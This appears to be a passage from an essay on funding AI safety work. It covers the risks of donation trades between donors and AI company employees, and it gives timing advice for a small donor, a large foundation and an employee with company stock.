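Stein-Perlman warned that such deals are treacherous between people who share only some of their values. The early donor gives first and then has to trust the engineer for a year, during which the shares might halve. Each of them also gains by offering something they would have funded anyway, and the other can't easily check whether they are doing this. In 2028 they may disagree about whether the campaign is still the one they had in mind, perhaps because it has started criticising Anthropic.

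A trade can also undermine a group's independence. An early donor who gave METR money on an engineer's instructions would break its rule against gifts directed by AI company employees, even if the donor had never worked in AI. Trades involving candidates could be worse, since reimbursing someone for a campaign contribution is illegal. Donors who try this should probably stick to ordinary charities and small sums, and tell the recipient who chose the gift.

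### A small donor, a foundation and an employee

A small donor with $50,000 who knows of even one gift with a real deadline, to a group that is ready to use the money, should probably make that gift unless an ordinary project looks at least two or three times as good. Many donors won't know of one, and they shouldn't treat an ordinary gift as urgent. They could help a sound small group avoid cutting staff, or support work that neither Good Ventures nor Anthropic's staff seems likely to fund. The weakest choice is usually a popular group with a rich backer, because the gift may only replace money the backer would have given.

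A large foundation can't follow the same rule, because it can pay for nearly all the urgent work it finds and still have most of its budget left. If Coefficient Giving moved even a fifth of its AI safety money out of ordinary work this year, groups would lose about $200 million, and few other early donors could replace it. This would create a larger bridge funding problem than the one the foundation was trying to solve. It would do better to keep supporting its best grantees through 2028 and reduce its share only once other donors have paid, rather than in response to pledges from Anthropic's founders.

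An AI company employee who can sell some stock now can put the cash toward urgent gifts and lobbying groups this winter, then give locked shares, especially those that attract a company match, to ordinary charities after May. They can also learn more than any outside adviser about which groups later donors will fund by asking twenty colleagues about their plans. If most of them name the same five groups, those groups can probably wait until the summer, provided they have enough money to last that long. The employee could then give this winter's money to a good group that nobody named.
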